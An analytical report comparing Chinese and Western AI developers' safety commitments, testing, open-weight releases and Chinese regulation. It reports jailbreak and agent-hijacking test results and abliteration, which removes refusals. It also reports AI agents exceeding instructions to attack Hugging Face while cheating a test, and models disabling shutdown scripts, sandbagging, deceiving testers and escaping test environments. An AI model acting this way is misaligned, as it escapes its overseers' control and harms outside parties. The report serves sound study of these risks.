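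That is a higher rate of participation than at Seoul, where 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. But the Chinese companies had to produce much less. A Seoul framework commits one named company to its own thresholds and procedures, so readers can later check whether it followed them. The Chinese disclosures are short summaries of common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found fairly generic and of little help in understanding what any single company does. They are reasonable evidence that most signatories took part in the follow-up, but weak evidence of how thoroughly any signatory tests its models.

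### Was there an unsigned second round?

Eight days after the disclosures, CAICT and several partners presented a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They released it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes.

The first five promises stayed the same. A new seventh promise commits companies to take part in international discussions on AI safety and to share what they learn about identifying and reducing risks. It also covers public education about AI.

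The sixth promise changed the most. Companies would now assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, which brings the text closer to Western concerns about misuse. But the revision dropped the reference to agents and robots and the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original came to a promise about misalignment. The revised text doesn't define the frontier risks that companies are supposed to prevent.

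AI Frontiers described this as a second round of commitments and treated DeepSeek's absence as significant. Others reply that the document was a plan for the alliance's future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet.

CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), mostly supports the reply. It doesn't list the companies that signed, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence. According to the announcement, the text was launched by the association's members. The association's founders were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, and none was a commercial AI developer. CAICT also said it would work with the signatories to implement the revised text through disclosures and testing.

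As well as being a work plan, the document is a list of promises in the same form as the December 2024 version. DeepSeek's signature on that version still stands, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek or any other company accepted the two changed promises.

### Promises about agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments for AI agents, in an effort led by the industry alliance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter does not list the companies or the terms.

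OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, was spreading quickly in China when a warning about security risks in some versions appeared in the industry ministry's vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The alliance then began testing the cloud companies that host such agents and collecting good practices from them.

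Those warnings mostly concerned outsiders exploiting an agent. The attack on Hugging Face five months later came from agents that exceeded their developer's instructions without any outside attacker. Concordia AI does not describe the terms that would show whether the 13 companies promised anything about this second danger.

In February 2026, CAICT also expanded its own benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This could give signatories a common way to keep their promise to test models. However, CAICT has normally published results without naming the models, and its plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks.

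### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework came from a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for any developer of general-purpose models. It covers six tasks: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and organising responsibility for this work within the company.

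The framework has two levels of threshold. A red line marks an intolerable risk. An early warning indicator, or yellow line, comes before it, so that a developer has time to respond. Concordia AI lists the dangers they cover:

- hacking;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI that carries out AI research without human control;
- strategic deception, including models that scheme against their developers;
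- self-replication, in which a model copies itself;
- collusion between AI systems.

Under the technical report that accompanies the framework, a model below the yellow line is fit for routine use. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The Chinese industry commitments have no such rule for when to stop. They also barely address misalignment, whereas four of the framework's seven dangers concern what AI systems might do on their own.

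The lines come from what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law", the principle that a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress should follow the diagonal. A developer whose models become more capable without becoming safer moves off the diagonal towards a red line.

The laboratory and Concordia AI used the framework to evaluate 18 models from China and abroad. According to AI Frontiers, they ran their tests with Inspect, software made by the UK's AI Security Institute, and built on the best foreign practice. Shared software makes results easier to compare, which would help if the two countries wanted to check each other's models.

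But a laboratory can test a company's model without the company agreeing to stop at a red line. A year after the framework came out, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, so none of the three had publicly adopted this one. Zhipu's failure is harder to excuse because it could have met its Seoul obligation by adapting a document that a respected, state-backed Chinese institute had already written.

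### Are Chinese and Western promises converging?

In January 2025, Singer argued that there was a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards. He thought the Chinese promises could carry more weight than their voluntary status suggests. The industry ministry backs the alliance, and the alliance's earlier work has led into regulation before. Its recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

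Singer also hoped for further convergence, with more Chinese companies signing the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publishing safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days after his article appeared, but the frameworks he hoped for did not follow. So far, Chinese companies have joined Western developers in statements of principle more readily than in publishing documents that outsiders could hold them to.

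Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objects that the two sides mean different things by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and for the Chinese state it includes the political security of the Communist Party. Ten of the 17 companies that signed in December 2024 had contributed to official standards that require developers to test models for forbidden political content. Colville thinks those standards are probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" means in the pledge. On that reading, a company could red-team a model thoroughly but test only whether it criticises the government.

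This is a good reason not to treat the word "red-teaming" as proof that a company tests for dangerous abilities. But it doesn't show that the companies test only for political content, since a developer can do both. The December 2024 text mentions neither censorship nor biological weapons, and either kind of test would satisfy it. CAICT's interest in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, and the dangers it added to its benchmark in 2026, suggest that at least some of the people behind the commitments have catastrophic risks in mind. The July 2025 disclosures are too generic to show what the companies themselves do.

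Some people at Chinese companies have gone further than their employers. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists in July 2025 that called for red lines that every country could verify. That October, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a call by the Future of Life Institute to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the institute's index, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed. These signatures don't bind StepFun or Zhipu, but they are evidence that concern about losing control of AI is not only Western.

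Much of the convergence between Chinese and Western developers on pledges to pause development has come from Western developers changing their position. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. A Chinese developer that declines to make such a pledge is therefore closer to its American competitors' position than it was when the Chinese commitments appeared in December 2024. The four Western companies remain signatories of the Seoul commitments, however, and unlike Zhipu they have published frameworks that outsiders can criticise.

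## Do Chinese developers' safety practices match Western ones?

Most Chinese developers publish less about the safety of their models than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and make less use of outside testers before a release. Some Western companies, such as xAI and Mistral, do about as badly. Chinese models have probably become better at refusing harmful requests. But Chinese developers usually publish the weights of their best models, and anyone who downloads those weights can remove the refusals.

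### What did the AI Safety Index find?

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in six areas for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report concerns. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, used this evidence to grade the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They applied a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies against each other. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score. The table shows three of the six areas.

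| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
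| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its own table but a C+ in its text.)

A company's country explains only part of its grade. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two grades apart, and the three failing companies come from the United States, China and France. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral.

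All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. The reviewers found little of substance to assess. Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms, where they scored above Meta and xAI. That area combines safety benchmark scores with publicly reported incidents, such as xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly mass-producing sexual abuse images of children. Much of the evidence on incidents comes from lawsuits and news stories, so a company with few American or European users is less likely to have incidents on its record.

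The index relies mostly on public information, and the institute can't verify what companies tell it. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, but the three companies that failed didn't answer them, and neither did Alibaba. A failing grade may therefore mean that a company takes few precautions, or only that it discloses few of them. The institute couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish that information.

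Some indicators also suit Western companies better. The index counts whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice and whether it has reported to a safety process run by the G7, which China does not belong to. To reduce this bias, the institute briefed reviewers on Chinese regulation. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance.

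### Do they publish their rules and test results?

Western and Chinese developers are moving further apart on published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published one.

The Western safety frameworks are weak, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, since thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

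Even a weak framework, if published, helps outsiders notice when a company changes its commitments. The institute's reviewers could criticise Anthropic for loosening its promise to pause because Anthropic had published both versions, whereas nobody outside Zhipu would know if it loosened its internal plan for controlling advanced AI.

Chinese developers are also far behind in publishing safety test results with their models. SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Only nine releases, about 1%, came with safety results, according to a summary on the Russian site SecurityLab. Another 16 got results after a median of 42 days. Only three of the nine documents available at launch covered hacking or biological risks.

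The 1% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The developers averaged about 95 releases each, so the count must include many minor versions that a Western company might not fully test either. SemiAnalysis also counted only published results, and a developer may test a model without publishing the results. But 93% of the reasoning models had no published results, and these are among the models for which testing matters most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document how they evaluate their flagship models.

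### How well do the safeguards hold?

The best Chinese models seem to be catching up at refusing harmful requests, but DeepSeek's were still much easier to jailbreak than American ones in September 2025. That month CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

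CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an agent malicious instructions to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The US government had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large for the government's presentation to explain.

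CAISI's results for a newer Chinese model were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes four kinds of test on the Zhipu model:

- **Malicious requests.** CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it.
- **Building attacks.** CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known vulnerability into an attack, without an openly malicious purpose. It never refused.
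- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.
- **Hijacking.** No publicly known attack succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their customers get. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might add to its online service. This favours the American models, but it fairly represents what somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 can do.

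These results show that the 2025 figures no longer describe Chinese models in general. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report from June 2026, still cited the finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The results don't show that DeepSeek has improved, since GLM-5.2 is another company's model and the tests were different.

NIST reports that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks in a test that CAISI and the UK's AISI ran in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The best American models completed it in six or seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability, so the result doesn't show which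 country's models refuse more.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives a better view of trends, because it tests American and Chinese models repeatedly. It scores them on the risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers an earlier round of testing, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. The scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, for example on hacking. The American models scored low even though they were among the most capable, so safeguards must strongly affect the scores. The later fall in the Chinese models' scores therefore probably reflects better safeguards.

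A May 2026 report in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that safeguards against misuse were getting better while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The danger from models has probably grown faster than developers have improved the models' refusals.

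Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. In 2025 the state think tank CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. People without expertise got working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts, according to issue 24 of AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get past their safeguards. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk.

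### Who checks the models?

Chinese models get plenty of outside testing, but much of it happens after release. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 after downloading it. Users can learn about risks from such a test, and the developer can use the results to make its next model safer, but the test comes too late to keep a dangerous model from the public.

In October 2026, about two months after Zhipu published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, the security company Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 complex cyberattack scenarios at least once. Irregular had not seen an openly available model do better. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at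 developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The leading Western companies bring in outside testers earlier, but these testers are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, and that almost no company gets an independent review of its own evaluations. No company had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm.

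It is unknown whether Chinese and Western developers are converging on outside evaluation. Since October, METR's staff have had access to Anthropic similar to that of employees, which is well beyond anything in the index. Zhipu let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but it is unclear how free they were to criticise it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT still does not name most of the models it tests.

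### Safety research and incident reports

Chinese companies do some safety research, though it mostly concerns everyday problems with their products. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Zhipu with safety research built into its products, and Alibaba with openness about how often its models misbehave. But they saw little attention to the danger of losing control of very advanced AI. All three Chinese companies they graded failed the area covering plans for this danger, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+.

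More recent steps by Chinese companies are encouraging. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task. DeepSeek's work is relevant to misalignment as well as product quality, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test.

State-backed laboratories and universities do much of the Chinese research on dangerous AI abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, which tests whether models can hack realistic networks. In the first round, in 2025, none of the seven models tested got past real defences. In a later round, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, three models succeeded against some defended targets: Claude Sonnet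 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. Claude scored highest overall, at 0.335, while the best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190.

This research is becoming more similar to Western work in its methods and subjects. A company can use it to find out how dangerous its model is, but there is no evidence that MiniMax, for instance, changed its plans because of its score.

Incident reporting is hard to compare. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The index records one Alibaba incident in which an agent acted without permission, and the reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed it". Outsiders can't distinguish a Chinese company that reports an incident only to its government from one that reports nothing, so it is unknown whether reporting practices are converging.

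Employees can also report incidents, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute recommended that Zhipu and Alibaba set one up.

### Which releases have companies held back?

Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest example of restraint by a Chinese developer. A Concordia AI researcher said it was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Concordia AI also reported in October that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence.

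American companies have been more willing to withhold models. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, partly because it went beyond the task it was given. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is free to download, repeatedly ignored instructions. OpenAI and Irregular used different tests, so they may not have seen the same behaviour. Even so, no Chinese developer is known to have withheld a finished model on safety grounds.

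Chinese and Western practices are converging slightly, because Chinese developers previously had no public delays and have now had a short one. The practices may not converge much further while Chinese developers release open weights, since a developer cannot hold back a model it has already published.

### Why do open weights matter so much?

To stop people from misusing a model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and add safeguards around it, such as filters on questions and answers, identity checks and staff who look for suspicious accounts. These added safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply when somebody downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

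The models still have their trained refusals, but users can remove them. CAISI mentions abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing. CAISI tested only models with their refusals intact, so a determined attacker could achieve at least what its results show.

According to ChinaTechNews, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor what the model was doing. A downloaded copy keeps only the protection from training, because the screening and monitoring systems are not part of the weights.

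A closed model with imperfect refusals is still easier to protect than a downloadable one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 or 12 on Gemini. But OpenAI and Google can close the account of somebody who keeps trying, whereas a developer can't cut off somebody running a downloaded model.

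Developers also can't correct a mistake after publishing weights. If researchers find a new danger in a closed model, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. A Chinese developer can publish a safer version of an open model, but people can keep using the old one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI describing this as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

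Chinese developers differ most from the leading Western companies in publishing their models' weights. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have published the weights of their most capable models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. Some other Western companies, including Meta and Mistral, also publish weights. Chinese open models improved quickly in 2026, so publishing them now releases more dangerous abilities than it did a year ago.

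### Why do Chinese developers publish weights?

Publishing weights helps Chinese developers win users. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US congressional commission on China (USCC), explains that permissive licences and low prices speed up global adoption, and that openness lets Chinese developers learn from one another's work. Customers can also run an open model on their own chips, which helps a developer that is short of chips.

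Keeping a model closed would also earn less in China than in the United States, so Chinese developers give up less by publishing it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they make little money at home from running models for customers, except in video generation.

Competition then pushes other developers to release open models. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 after open rivals did well, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. The government has also encouraged openness, although Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that this support may not last.

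### What do defenders of open weights say?

The best example for defenders of open weights is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Guardrails on American frontier models blocked the company's requests for help, so it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating an attack often involves the same code and questions as carrying one out, so guardrails meant to stop attackers may also keep victims from getting help.

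The permissiveness that CAISI counted against GLM-5.2 probably made the model useful to Hugging Face. The example shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could give verified security teams a less restricted model if they approved those teams before an emergency.

Zhipu makes a broader version of this argument, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, and it offers to scan open-source projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Finding flaws helps defenders only if they fix them before attackers use them. Attackers can search for flaws with the same model, and they need only one that is unfixed.

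Openness also makes independent research easier. Without asking Zhipu, CAISI could check that GLM-5.2 performed as claimed, and a university could study why the model misbehaves. Outsiders can study closed models only as far as their owners allow, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Openness benefits safety in this way, most of all when a model is too weak to do serious harm.

The argument for openness was stronger in 2024, when criminals could learn little from a typical open model that they couldn't find with a search engine, than it is now. According to NIST, Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if somebody gives it initial access. Supporters of open weights need to show that the benefits have grown as fast as this danger.

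### Are Chinese developers turning to closed models?

Anthropic has said that some Chinese companies now keep their best models private, but other signs of a turn towards closed models are weak. Moonshot and Zhipu each withheld a new model's weights for a few weeks, then published them. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came with a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can restrict how honest companies use a model, but criminals will ignore it.

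The Chinese government hasn't settled how openly developers can release their AI models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that President Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability" without explaining how to balance them. In October, Beijing proposed export controls that would cover transferring AI models abroad but not foreigners' use of them online. State media then announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

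If such rules led Chinese companies to sell online access instead of publishing weights, they could monitor users and close accounts. That would bring them closer to Western practice, even if the government's motive was to protect Chinese technology. For now, the registrations suggest that open releases will continue.

### How far have Western standards slipped?

Western standards have slipped enough that a smaller gap between Western and Chinese developers wouldn't necessarily mean Chinese practice had improved. The Future of Life Institute's previous index, from winter 2025, included eight of the nine companies. Since then, only Meta's overall grade has risen. Grades fell for OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and stayed the same for the other three.

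Four Western companies had weakened their promises to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A company can also keep its framework but overrule the people who apply it, as OpenAI's leaders can with its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually lifted their bans on military uses, though Anthropic still refuses some uses. The US government accuses DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military. Zhipu and Alibaba deny this.

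The most serious Western weakness involved models that companies use internally before selling them. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an internal OpenAI prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Western developers hardly had a standard here for Chinese developers to match until Anthropic and OpenAI began letting in embedded evaluators in the autumn.

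## Does Chinese state regulation restrain Chinese developers?

Chinese regulation tightly restrains what public chatbots say but does little to limit how dangerous a model a company may build. Developers need state approval before launching a chatbot in China, which no American law requires. The tests for approval mostly concern political content and harm to users. Chinese officials have written more about losing control of AI since 2024, but they have imposed few duties on developers to address it.

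### How a chatbot gets approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots and image generators. Concordia AI, in its review of 2024, compares the process to a licensing system. A developer goes through these steps:

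1. It filters its training data and checks how its staff label that data.
2. It tests the model against a bank of questions and writes up the results as a security assessment.
3. It gives regulators access to the unreleased model so that they can check its answers themselves.
4. It gets approval from the provincial office of the CAC, and then from the national one.
5. After launch, it displays the model's name and registration number in the product.

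An app that merely sends its users' questions to an approved model has an easier route and registers only with the local office.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that use someone else's model. Approvals rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to more than 65 a month in September and October 2026.

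### What the tests look for

The questions follow a security standard from TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. According to China Media Project, each developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of output its service offers, and must update them at least once a month.

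The standard lists 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination, would be familiar abroad, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity and social stability. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model classes advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Other questions present Taiwan's move to democracy as a threat to national unity.

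The effects are visible in the models' answers. China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models replied only that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added praise for official ones. These are single answers, so they are weak evidence of how often each model behaves this way.

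A model's weights store what it learns in training, including how to answer political questions. If Beijing were as firm about models refusing to help with biological weapons as it is about their political answers, Chinese models downloaded abroad would refuse too, though users could remove that behavior.

An earlier version of the official testing standard, from February 2024, mentioned deception, self-replication and misuse in hacking and biology as long-term risks. But Concordia AI found that the document concentrated on forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations. A model that gave good answers on topics such as Taiwan could pass without anyone testing whether it could hack into a power company.

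### Labels and AI companions

Other Chinese rules protect the public from deception and unhealthy products. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's data. A scammer can crop out the notice, but the tag may still help a platform recognise the file. These rules build on a 2023 deepfake regulation, which already required labels and made users register under their real names.

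In 2026 China also regulated AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the final rules as encouraging such services in principle while setting limits on them. Under the limits described in the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, a provider has to remind users after two hours how long they have been talking, warn users who seem dependent, and let users leave without the chatbot trying to keep them.

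Providers of AI companions must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when they substantially change its technology, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Those thresholds make sense for a product that might make people lonely or addicted, but they would be a poor guide to severe risks, since a model can be very dangerous even when only a dozen engineers have access to it.

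### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply when a company offers a service to the public in China. They don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and they don't require permission to train a model, however capable.

Suppose a Chinese developer's internal prototype had attacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI's did. The developer would not have had to register the prototype, so the CAC would not have seen it and no question bank would have applied to it. China's laws against hacking might have applied afterwards, but the registration system would not have required the developer to monitor its agents or contain them properly.

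Open-weight models are another gap in China's rules. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a group of Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that China regulates providers of AI services but exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They thought this was good for innovation, but suggested more caution with frontier models because criminals might misuse open ones in extreme ways.

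That gap may be closing. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry led private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* said officials might set stricter rules for some open models than for others.

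Beijing proposed export controls that October, but Concordia AI concluded that they were "not the end of open weight". Export controls would also be an indirect way to prevent misuse. Beijing may restrict a model because criminals could use it or because foreign competitors could learn from it, and only the first reason would lead it to protect people in China from the model too.

China's leaders have so far accepted the risk of open models. As Webster points out, they let DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Open models earn China goodwill abroad, bring customers to its cloud companies and compete with American products at low cost. An analyst on the Sinica Podcast said the state weighs how competitive Chinese models are, what they could do in cyberattacks, and whether people can control them.

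### From censorship to loss of control

Chinese policy documents now discuss severe risks at length. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and grouped AI with biosecurity and natural disasters. That September, TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentioned biological misuse, hacking and loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as little more than a declaration of principles.

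Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, covered catastrophic risks more fully and recommended measures for each stage of a model's life, including research and development, which the registration rules miss. But Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), stressed that the framework was not binding. They thought it was useful mainly as an early sign of what Chinese technical standards, and possibly regulations, might contain.

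TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published the same month, show how slowly such ideas reach practical documents. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies when to suspend a service and notify regulators. Their examples include personal data leaks and large-scale misinformation. They mention AI-driven hacking only briefly and don't mention loss of control.

China's October 2025 amendment to its Cybersecurity Law is the clearest case of a severe-sounding concern reaching national law without restraining any company. The amendment added the law's first mention of AI, in an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. The article is in a chapter about what the government will do, and it gives developers no new duties.

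TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most specific so far. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and might advance faster than humans can control it. It lists models that gain access to systems without permission, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. One passage describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did badly on tests, and broke out of a test environment to attack a real system. The passage doesn't name the company in the last case, but the description matches OpenAI's agents.

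The committee released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower frontier AI development. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that such American warnings had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. But the new framework still calls innovation the "first priority", and it remains guidance, so a developer can ignore its advice on shutdown or deception without breaking any rule.

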